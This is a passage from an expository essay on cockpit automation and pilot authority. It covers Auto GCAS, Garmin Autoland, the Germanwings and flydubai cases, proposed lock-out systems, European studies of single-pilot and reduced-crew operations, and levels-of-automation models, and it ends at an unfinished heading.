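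MCAS moved the trim against the pilot in much the same way, but this rule covers autopilots, flight directors and autothrottles. Because MCAS worked only in manual flight, it came under a separate rule for systems that improve an aircraft's stability. Under that rule, pilots must be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. Other rules required alerts that a crew could understand even when several sounded at once, and a design that minimised crew error.

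The rules already required most of what the MAX lacked. The weakness was that manufacturers, when showing compliance, could assume the pilot would respond promptly and correctly. The autopilot rule contains a similar assumption, that the pilot begins to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time".

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and it wanted aircraft to show crews which action matters most when several alerts go off at once.

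A certification law that Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX that were still awaiting approval at that deadline, on condition that Boeing equip the whole MAX fleet with a further check on angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

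## When automation should take control from the pilot

On Qantas 72 and in the 737 MAX crashes, the software was wrong and the pilots needed to be able to stop it. But giving pilots final authority only makes sense if they are conscious, know the aircraft's orientation and want to land safely, and on some flights no pilot at the controls has met all three conditions.

In August 2005 the cabin of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off from Cyprus, and both pilots passed out for lack of oxygen. The automation flew the aircraft to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died. In March 2016 the captain of another 737, Flydubai flight 981, became disoriented while abandoning a landing at Rostov-on-Don in Russia and held the trim switch nose-down for 12 seconds, causing a crash that killed 62 people. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately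 flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain.

Envelope protection is no answer to these cases, because an aircraft can stay within the protected limits until it hits a mountain.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, for fighters. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, or lose track of the ground while concentrating on a target. By Lockheed Martin's count, controlled flight into the ground caused about a quarter of F-16 losses but three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014. It works like this:

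1. The computer compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of terrain heights.
2. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 *g* at that moment.
3. As long as this escape path clears the terrain by a set margin, the computer leaves the controls alone. As the margin runs out, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display close in on each other.
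4. When the arrowheads meet, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the computer hands control back.

The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time by squeezing a paddle switch on the control stick.

The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. To find out how late the computer could wait, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up at the last moment they could tolerate. They nearly always pulled up with more than about a second and a half to spare, so a system that waits until less time than that remains will rarely interrupt an attentive pilot.

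In May 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 *g*. The student's F-16 fell from about 17,000 feet into a supersonic dive. The instructor, flying another aircraft, called twice over the radio for the student to recover. At about 8,800 feet Auto GCAS began pulling the F-16 out of the dive, and its lowest altitude was about 4,400 feet.

By the early 2020s the system had saved at least ten F-16s and 11 pilots, according to its developers. This count is more convincing than most counts of rescues by airline pilots, because the system acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the flight path is recorded. A few of the pilots might have noticed the danger in time, but not many, because the system acts so late. The count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

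An airliner version would have to act earlier than a fighter's. The height an aircraft loses in a pull-out depends roughly on how far the load exceeds 1 *g*. A fighter pulling 5 *g* exceeds it by 4 *g* and an airliner limited to 2.5 *g* by only 1.5 *g*, so from the same speed and dive angle the airliner loses about 2.7 times as much height. An airliner also climbs less steeply, and may need to turn away from a ridge that a fighter could clear. Because the computer has to act earlier, it will more often interrupt a pilot who was about to turn anyway. But airline pilots have no reason to fly low over mountains, so they should trigger the system far less often than fighter pilots would.

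### Garmin's emergency landing system

Auto GCAS needs a pilot again after a few seconds, whereas Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, completes the flight. The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020. No large airliner carries it, but more than 2,500 aircraft now do, from piston-engined aircraft to twin-engine jets (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

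1. Anyone aboard can start the system by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot appears to be unresponsive, for example after a loss of cabin pressure.
2. The computer chooses an airport, taking into account distance, fuel, weather, terrain and the length of the runway.
3. It sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code, announces its intentions to controllers in a synthetic voice, and shows the passengers what is happening.
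4. It flies the approach, controls the engines and prepares the aircraft for landing.
5. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts the engines down.

A pilot who is able to fly can cancel Autoland by pressing the ordinary autopilot disconnect button, so it is reasonable to let passengers activate it, even though one might do so without good reason. Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, describes a small turboprop with several activation buttons around the cabin.

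Autoland's first emergency use was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started by itself, sent controllers a message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

The announcement about incapacitation was wrong, though early news reports repeated it. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout. They left the system engaged because they were over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure or what else might have failed. They watched how it performed and were ready to take over.

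So the landing showed that the system can choose an airport and reach it in a real emergency, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot. It had wrongly inferred incapacitation from the cabin pressure. The mistake did no harm because the pilots could have cancelled the landing and chose not to. In October 2026 Daleo still counted only one recorded activation outside tests, which is weak evidence of reliability because even a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first activation.

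### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. About half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The autopilot and autothrottle then flew the aircraft steadily down towards the French Alps.

The captain buzzed to be let back in, then hammered on the door. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a pilot inside could refuse entry even to someone with the emergency code. Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. The ground-proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds. The aircraft hit the mountain about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people aboard.

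The BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who had a history of severe depression, had acted deliberately. It also found that he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the flight to Barcelona that morning, also while alone in the cockpit.

The automation did what the co-pilot told it to. An autopilot that rejected any target altitude below the surrounding terrain would have blocked the command, whatever the reason for it. This check would be simple and would also catch honest mistakes. But it would not have stopped a determined co-pilot, who could have disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. Automatic ground avoidance would have prevented that too, but not in the form used on fighters, because the co-pilot could have held down the switch that cancels it.

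### The flydubai attack of 30 September 2026

Eleven years later, a co-pilot allegedly tried to crash flydubai flight 1073, from Dubai to Tel Aviv, with 174 passengers aboard. The fullest official account is a 9 October statement by the attorney general of the United Arab Emirates, summarised in Associated Press' *FlyDubai co-pilot intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport* (2026). The statement alleges that the co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, planned to seize the aircraft and fly it into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport, and that he had used two earlier flights to learn the route.

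The evidence for the assault is stronger than the evidence for the plan. According to Pavithran, in *flydubai incident*, a forensic examination found head injuries consistent with the cockpit's emergency axe, and the attorney general said this matched the accounts of the captain, the suspect and witnesses. The alleged plan rests heavily on what prosecutors describe as a detailed confession, made with a lawyer present. The investigation was still open at the time of the statement, and the allegations remain subject to the legal process.

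Exactly how the aircraft came to dive is also unclear. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) cites tracking data showing that it lost about 17,000 feet in a minute, while Payne and Plucinska (2026), in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*, give 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. The average rate of descent was therefore somewhere between 17,000 and 32,000 feet a minute, several times that of a normal emergency descent. Ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) relays two claims that are not official findings. An Italian newspaper reported that the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot and forced the dive, and Boeing captains who watched a passenger's video thought the emergency lighting might mean that the engines had been off.

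People recovered the aircraft, including a captain and co-pilot who happened to be aboard because they were scheduled to fly the return leg. According to the official account, the return captain noticed the cockpit door opening and closing repeatedly, entered with the access code and found the co-pilot on duty attacking the captain on duty. A cabin crew member and several passengers helped restrain the attacker. The two return pilots then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. Earlier reports emphasised the wounded captain's role in opening the door from inside, and both versions may be true. Associated Press also credits passengers with helping to steady the aircraft.

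Macmillan (2026), in *The Flydubai attack reveals the threat from within that airlines must confront*, argues that safety should not depend on luck or on the bravery of a wounded captain and passengers. Screening is the obvious alternative, but the suspect had a valid licence and had passed the required background checks, according to Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026). Al-Monitor mentions media reports that Oman had barred the co-pilot from flying because of extremist views. If correct, these reports would point to a failure to share information. Airline executives quoted by Payne and Plucinska conceded that it is hard to guard against a rogue pilot.

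### What a lock-out would have to detect

Engineers have proposed a more drastic remedy: letting the aircraft lock out everyone in the cockpit. In 2006 Boeing received a patent for an autopilot with its own protected power supply that nobody aboard could switch off. A pilot could activate it with a button, sensors could activate it if someone tried to force the cockpit door, or people on the ground could activate it by radio. The button and sensors are meant to stop hijackers in the cabin. Only the radio command would be of much use against a hostile pilot, and people on the ground would have to find out in time. After the Germanwings crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency suggested developing technology to take over an aircraft from the ground.

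In the Germanwings case, people on the ground had almost ten minutes to respond. In the flydubai case, they would have had at most a minute once the dive began, so a lock-out would have had to detect the attack without their help. Each signal it might have used can also appear in a genuine emergency.

| Signal | Where it appeared | How it could be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| A target altitude below the terrain | Germanwings | A pilot turns the knob too far |
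| No answer to controllers | Germanwings | The radio has failed, or the crew is too busy |
| A colleague locked out of the cockpit | Germanwings | The pilot inside suspects a hijacking |
| The autopilot off in a steep dive | flydubai, according to press reports | The crew has lost control and is trying to recover |
| Engines shut down in flight | flydubai, possibly | The crew is restarting them, as the checklist on US Airways 1549 required |

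Combining the signals would help, but a pilot defending the aircraft can produce several of them at once. In April 1994 an off-duty FedEx employee attacked the three crew members of a DC-10 with hammers shortly after it left Memphis. The first officer, who had a fractured skull, rolled the aircraft almost upside down and dived steeply to keep the attacker off balance while the others fought him. The crew landed safely. Software that treated violent manoeuvres as hostile might have blocked their best defence.

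A lock-out would also have to fly the aircraft after taking control. On the flydubai flight, it would have had to pull out of the dive and land by itself, possibly after restarting the engines. Locking out every pilot would have excluded the two who saved the flight. To let some pilots back in, the system would need a way to distinguish them from the attacker, and a licence or access code would not be enough because the suspect was a qualified member of the crew.

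The cockpit door is a precedent. It keeps attackers in the cabin away from the controls, on the assumption that whoever is inside can be trusted. In *What the Flydubai Incident Reveals About When a Pilot Becomes the Threat*, Kluger (2026) asks whether hardened doors can themselves be dangerous. The door was dangerous on the Germanwings flight because it protected the attacker from the captain. On the flydubai flight, a rescuer was able to get in using the access code.

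### False activation and hacking

Hostile pilots are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly lock out innocent ones. Suppose a pilot tries to crash one flight in 100 million, and a lock-out system catches every attempt but also activates by mistake on one flight in a million. It would produce 100 false lock-outs for every real one. If each attempt would otherwise have succeeded, the system saves lives only if fewer than one false lock-out in 100 ends in a crash. A false lock-out is most likely when sensors have failed or the aircraft is behaving strangely, which is also when an automatic landing is least likely to work.

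An automatic system could realistically take control because of false data. Since 2023, fake satellite-navigation signals near conflict zones have shifted the positions that airliners compute and set off false terrain warnings. Crews who could see they were at 35,000 feet ignored the warnings to pull up. An automatic system would need to make a similar check, for instance by comparing the satellite position with the inertial sensors and the radio altimeter before it acts.

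Hacking is more dangerous for a lock-out than for other automation because the crew cannot overrule a lock-out. An attacker could try to use any radio link that lets the authorities take control of an aircraft, and a single flaw could expose every aircraft of the same type. Leaving out the link prevents attacks by that route, but does not remove the risk of tampered software or an insider on the ground. It also removes the only trigger in Boeing's patent that could work against a hostile pilot.

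A system that nobody can switch off is also a safety risk, because crews need to be able to cut the power to almost any equipment that overheats or catches fire. In 1998 an electrical fire brought down Swissair flight 111, an MD-11, with 229 people aboard. But letting pilots cut the power to a lock-out would also let an attacker disable it.

### Narrow intervention or general authority

Auto GCAS avoids most of these problems because it responds to the aircraft's path rather than to an assessment of the pilot. An imminent collision with a hillside requires the same response whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or malicious. A lock-out, by contrast, depends on knowing the pilot's intentions and keeps control long after the first danger has passed.

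| | Auto GCAS | Autoland | Proposed lock-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An escape path about to close | A button, or signs that the pilot is unresponsive | Evidence of hostile intent, or a command from the ground |
| How long it acts | Seconds | Until the aircraft has stopped | Until the aircraft has stopped |
| Can the pilot cancel it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost of a false activation | A sudden climb | An unplanned landing, if nobody cancels | A crew that cannot deal with an emergency |
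| Unconscious pilot | Prevents the immediate collision | Lands the aircraft | Lands the aircraft, if it detects the problem |
| Hostile pilot | Little help, because the pilot can cancel | Little help, for the same reason | Helps if detection and landing both work |

One compromise is a ground avoidance system that the pilot cannot cancel. It might have prevented the Germanwings crash, unless the co-pilot had found another way to bring the aircraft down. But the system would have to switch off near runways so that aircraft could land. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, faced a similar problem with "soft walls", which he proposed after the 2001 attacks. The aircraft would store a map of forbidden airspace and resist the pilot's steering more strongly as it got closer. That could protect a city centre or a power station, but hardly an airport terminal, the alleged target in the flydubai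 case, because airliners have to pass close to terminals to land.

The evidence supports automation that takes control late, for a stated physical reason, and lets the pilot override it. Auto GCAS has prevented crashes, and Autoland would at least have given the passengers on the Helios flight a chance. Neither limits what a capable pilot can do. Extending them to airliners is worthwhile and mainly an engineering problem. Against hostile pilots, a second trusted person who can get into the cockpit has so far worked better than any software. Nobody has yet described a lock-out that would have detected the flydubai attack without also endangering a crew like FedEx's.

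Before allowing a lock-out to override pilots, airlines could run its detection software on ordinary flights, without connecting it to the controls, to find out how often it would activate wrongly. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happens less than once in 100 million flights, the software would have to run for about 300 million flights without a false activation, which is more than seven years of the world's airline traffic.

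## Whether automation can replace the second pilot

A second pilot protects a flight against ordinary mistakes and illness far more often than against a hostile colleague. Two proposals would leave one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner and rely on automation to make up for the missing pilot. In June 2025, Dutch and German researchers working for EASA reported that nobody could yet show that even the more modest proposal would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

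### What the second pilot contributes

The second pilot checks the first pilot's actions, shares the work, and takes over if the first becomes incapacitated.

Software could do some of the second pilot's checking, such as comparing the altitude a pilot selects with the one a controller sent by data link. It would have more trouble judging whether the pilot has picked a sensible airport for a passenger with a heart attack. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that current technology cannot cross-check every task and decision, so a lone pilot would have to check some of their own work. The pilot might then miss a mistake because of the same misunderstanding that caused it.

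Even with the autopilot on, a lone pilot would have to talk to controllers and cabin crew, run the checklists and plan any diversion.

The accident record shows how much it matters to have a second pilot who can take over when the other is incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and other on-demand flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights it happened 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. The charter figures may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time, but the airline record is hard to explain without the second pilot.

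Automation that replaces the second pilot has to do as well as real second pilots, who sometimes miss things. Three pilots let the speed fall too far on Asiana 214. In a 1971 experiment that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took a minute and a half on average, and sometimes four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated.

### The two proposals

Under extended minimum crew operations, a flight would carry two pilots, who would take turns resting during the cruise for up to two and a half hours at a time. On today's long-haul flights, two pilots stay at the controls while the others sleep. The proposal would extend controlled rest, an existing practice in which one of two pilots may nap in their seat. European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and allows another 20 for the pilot to wake up fully before taking control.

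Under single-pilot operations, there would be no second pilot to wake.

| What the second pilot does | With one pilot resting in cruise | With one pilot for the whole flight |
|---|---|---|
| Checks actions and decisions | Software or the lone pilot does it until the other returns | Software, the pilot or someone on the ground does it throughout |
| Shares the work | The resting pilot can help, but only after waking | Automation or someone on the ground has to help |
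| Takes over from an incapacitated pilot | The aircraft has to detect the problem, stay stable and wake the other pilot | The aircraft has to detect the problem and land itself, or someone on the ground has to land it |

Many small aircraft, including some jets, already fly with one pilot. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Small aircraft are a poor precedent for airliners. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for them, partly because a crash kills fewer people.

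Single-pilot airliners would need far more automation. If the pilot collapsed just before touchdown, the aircraft would have to detect this and respond almost at once. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck infer that it would have to be able to fly autonomously, including abandoning a take-off and choosing an airport. Systems like Garmin's Autoland already do part of this on small aircraft. The pilot would then mostly monitor the automation, which Bainbridge thought people did badly, while staying ready to make difficult decisions at short notice.

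An operator on the ground could help the remaining pilot instead. Giving each aircraft its own operator would save no labour, since it would only move the second pilot's job to the ground. Sharing one operator among several aircraft would save labour, but that person would have to understand an emergency on an aircraft they had barely been watching. Either arrangement would also need a radio link that is reliable and secure against hackers.

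### How the European study worked

EASA commissioned the study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, whose partners included the German Aerospace Centre. The researchers asked whether each proposal could be as safe as today's flights with two pilots. They studied extended minimum crew operations in more depth than single-pilot operations, for which they made only a preliminary list of risks.

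The researchers first described how two pilots handle situations such as a fuel leak, turbulence or a call from the cabin, then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, but did not calculate an accident rate.

The researchers found that in many of these situations the lone pilot would have more work and nobody to check it, and the other pilot could not help immediately. Some system or procedure would have to make up for the missing help and checks. The manufacturers said they were developing such systems but did not give the researchers details, so the researchers could not estimate how well the systems would work.

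### Two emergencies in an A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong. After being called back, the captain was supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or helping with decisions, to represent the time needed to wake up fully.

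In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, improved and then had a heart attack, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the nearest obvious airport. Four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the doctor asked for an immediate landing. One chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the captain returned.

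In the second scenario, one hydraulic system overheated and another then lost its fluid. All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps. Their median rating of mental demand while alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 for the medical emergency, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because a second warning sounded. Pilots said afterwards that the A350's automation made the failure manageable, and that it would have been much harder to handle on an older Airbus.

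The rule about waiting 15 minutes worked badly. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain started helping too early, and captains are unlikely to sit and watch during a real emergency. In eight runs, the lone pilot diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and in half of those the crew later changed the airport. During the double hydraulic failure, one pilot flew on towards Iceland to wait for the captain, which took the aircraft further from the British airports.

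The captains had been awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and everyone knew that something would interrupt the rest period. Real crews would be sleepier, more surprised and under more pressure not to wake a colleague, especially if the flight could not legally continue to its destination without the planned rest. The experiment therefore probably understates the difficulties. But none of the crews flew the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so nobody knows how many of the mistakes two pilots would also have made.

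### An engine fire after a nap

In a second experiment, the resting pilot could sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, put five crews in an A320 simulator early in the morning, after the crews had slept less than four hours on average. The first officer slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone. Three crews had an engine fire within minutes of the first officer waking. The other two completed the full rest period and had the fire about an hour after the first officer woke.

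| Average time after the fire warning | Just woken (3 crews) | Awake for about an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew presses the engine's fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Warning clears | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. Their times differed much only on the last step, which was not urgent. But one of the three first officers who had just been woken felt unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs.

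The test was fairly easy because the first officers woke from light sleep and an engine fire has a clear warning and a checklist. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, generally affects accuracy more than speed, but the researchers mainly measured speed. They had planned to test ten crews twice each, but could recruit only five in ten months and did not pay them.

The captains may have been the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. But they had slept little and could not have the coffee they would normally use to stay awake. The experiment also did not compare them with captains who had company, so it cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of an early start.

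In an aeromedical paper hosted by the American pilots' union ALPA, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that data from today's long-haul flights is not a valid basis for predicting how boredom or sleep would affect alertness under the new arrangement. Ries Simons was also a subcontractor on the European study, so the paper is not independent support for it.

### If the lone pilot cannot fly

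In cruise, the autopilot can keep the aircraft level for some time after the lone pilot passes out, but it is hard to detect that this has happened. A pilot may do nothing for long stretches of a normal cruise, so software cannot treat inactivity as a sign of illness. The software could require the pilot to press a button now and then, as some trains do, or a camera could check for drooping eyelids. The camera can fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor, and Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation.

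Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot passed out at a random point between checks, the crew would find out after an average of seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a colleague took in the 1971 experiment. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Partial impairment seems to be much more common than collapse. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many pilots were probably describing tiredness. If only one in a hundred of these reports were serious, there would still be one serious case every 50,000 hours.

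A loss of cabin pressure could disable both pilots. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the resting pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask in that time. Aircraft could descend automatically, as some already do, but the descent takes longer than 15 seconds.

Even a healthy pilot may have to leave the controls. Pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and the proposed rest periods last up to two and a half hours. If the lone pilot cannot wait, a pilot who has just woken up will be in charge. Shorter rest periods would make this less likely, but pilots would sleep less.

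### What the conclusion means

Zon and Roelen conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They name incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main obstacles. EASA adds that the finding is based on current cockpit design.

The researchers did not show that such flights are unsafe, because neither experiment compared how often accidents, or at least serious errors, occur with one pilot and with two. The experiments were also too small to show that the flights are safe. All nine lone pilots in the A350 simulator switched off the right pumps, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28 percent.

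The case against flying with one pilot rests on more than a lack of data. The study identified specific jobs that the second pilot does better than any known system. Unless new equipment does those jobs as well or makes the flight safer in some other way, removing the second pilot is likely to add risk, though the study does not establish how much.

### Where the unions, Airbus and EASA stand

The unions want to keep two pilots on the flight deck at all times. Their paper for ICAO's 2025 assembly, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, comes from the international federations of pilots' associations (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA). It argues that the proposal is about labour costs and solves no safety problem, and that experienced pilots teach new ones by working with them for the whole flight. Pilots in the A320 experiment raised the same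 worry about training.

Pilots have an interest in rules that require more pilots, though that does not make their arguments wrong. Their paper goes further than the study it cites. It says the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", whereas the researchers found only that nobody could demonstrate equal safety. It also uses the study as evidence that flying alone increases fatigue, but the study had only five crews and no comparison group, so it cannot establish that.

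Airbus called extended minimum crew operations "an ambition for long haul flights" in the title of a 2022 presentation. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, Airbus's aims for the aircraft included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, handling failures better and allowing safe toilet breaks. These aims closely match the problems the study later found, so the disagreement is largely about whether Airbus can solve them. Airbus would benefit commercially from an aircraft that needs fewer pilots.

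The savings are less certain than either side suggests. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Airlines would save money mainly if regulators also let two pilots fly routes that now need three or four. Each rest period would then be essential to the flight, so a pilot flying alone would be more reluctant to interrupt the other's rest.

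EASA has so far sided with neither side. It says new cockpit technology must first be shown to help on flights with two pilots, and that it will focus its rulemaking on this. Its 2025 safety plan reflects this change. Equipment that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload might later support flights with fewer pilots.

EASA regulates both the manufacturers and the airlines, so it has an interest in appearing neutral, and it was cautious about publicity. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) reports that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and decided that they should not speak at public events. The final presentation was restricted, and 28 people attended. But manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions took part in the study's consultation group, and EASA published a result that disappointed the companies that had approached it with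 the idea.

### Who has to prove what

Manufacturers should have to show that one pilot with automation is as safe as two pilots. They want the change, and they have the design details that the researchers lacked. If critics instead had to prove that the change was dangerous, a company could strengthen its position by withholding information.

The meaning of "equal" is less clear. EASA asks for an equivalent overall level of safety, which would let an improvement in one area make up for a loss in another. For instance, pilots who had slept in cruise might land more safely, though the study could not determine whether they would be better rested. Zon and Roelen mostly took one situation at a time and asked whether something would replace the missing pilot. That test is stricter, because a flight could fail it and still be just as safe overall. The unions go further and say any change must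 improve safety.

Whether flying with one pilot counts as safe enough also depends on the baseline. Suppose new equipment halves the accident rate with two pilots, and removing one pilot then doubles it. One-pilot flights would be as safe as today's flights but would have twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights with the new equipment. EASA's definition would allow this because it compares the proposals with today's flights. The unions' view that automation should support pilots and not replace them amounts to using two-pilot flights with the new equipment as the baseline.

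Counting accidents is an impractical way to show equal safety by any of these measures. If two-pilot flights had one fatal accident in every five million flights, an airline would need 15 million lone-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no less safe. Even a system exactly as safe as today's would have only a 5 percent chance of completing that many flights without a fatal accident. Passengers would also bear the risk during the test.

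Engineers can instead multiply how often a problem occurs by how often the backup fails. Zon and Roelen put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour. To meet the catastrophic-failure limit of one in a billion, the backup could fail in at most one of every 1,000 incapacitations. Engineers could demonstrate that by simulating about 3,000 incapacitations without a backup failure.

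But Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a rate of medical incapacitation about 20 times lower. At that rate, the backup could fail one time in 45, and about 130 tests would be enough. The researchers' own figures therefore leave the required reliability very uncertain. The calculation is also pessimistic for cruise, where a late response is often harmless. It works only if the simulated collapses are more realistic than Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX were.

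Common problems are easier to measure, and EASA's plan to start with two pilots gives airlines a good way to do it. If crews notice subtle impairment twice per 1,000 hours, an airline that flies a million hours a year could compare a detector with a colleague's judgement in about 2,000 cases. Airlines could test automated cross-checks similarly, by recording which errors the software misses and the second pilot catches, while the second pilot is still there to correct them.

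Neither method covers a failure nobody has thought of, such as the damage to Qantas 32. Tests could show how well lone pilots cope with a wide range of unfamiliar failures, but not how often such failures will occur or how bad they will be. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by first allowing lone flying only on cargo flights, or on routes where a suitable airport is always close. Cargo flights would put fewer people at risk, though they often have no cabin crew to check on the pilot. Staying close to an airport would shorten an emergency, but it would rule out many of the long ocean crossings on which the manufacturers want to allow lone flying.

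## How to decide which tasks to automate and how much practice to keep

Designers usually automate one task, or part of a task, rather than a pilot's whole job. Airlines then decide how often crews should still do that task by hand. The two decisions affect each other because pilots get less practice at tasks that automation does for them.

### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

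Automation of the decision stage is rated on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A terrain warning to pull up is at about level 4. Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter up unless the pilot cancels, is closer to level 6.

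To choose a level of automation, the designer first considers how each option would affect the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action could do.

The effects of automation depend on which stage of a task is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which 30 people did a control task at various levels of automation. While the computer worked normally, they benefited most from having it carry out the action. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the action themselves recovered less well. If that holds in a cockpit, automatic steering helps most on ordinary flights but also creates the greatest need for separate practice.

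### One task: choosing where to divert

Suppose a passenger falls ill over the ocean and the crew has to pick another airport. The four stages call for different levels.

| Stage | What it involves | Reasonable level | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Weather, runways, fuel, closures | High | A computer can check every airport at once. One pilot in the A350 experiment chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed |
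| Analysing it | Whether the aircraft can reach each airport and stop there | High, with the inputs visible | This is mostly arithmetic, but the crew of Qantas 32 got no landing distance until they changed the weight they had entered |
| Deciding | Which airport to use | Medium: the computer ranks the options and the pilot chooses | The best choice may depend on facts the computer lacks, such as how ill the passenger is |
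| Acting | Flying there | High, with practice on other flights | The pilots need their attention for the diversion |

Another designer could use the same scheme and defend different levels. For example, a pilot who sees a ranked list may simply accept the top option. The display could reduce that risk by showing the weather and distances before the ranking.

The right level of automation also depends on who is available and how much time they have. If the only pilot is unconscious, the computer has to make the decision too, as Garmin's Autoland does. If the aircraft is two seconds from a hillside, a warning comes too late, so the computer has to act.

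Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear plants, doubt that models of this type describe how people behave in complex systems. They agree with Kaber that the outcome depends on more than how a person processes information. In a cockpit, it might also depend on the second pilot, the airline's rules and how tired the crew is. The four stages are therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting performance. They keep a designer from treating "automate the diversion" as a single yes-or-no question.

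### Keeping the pilot in command

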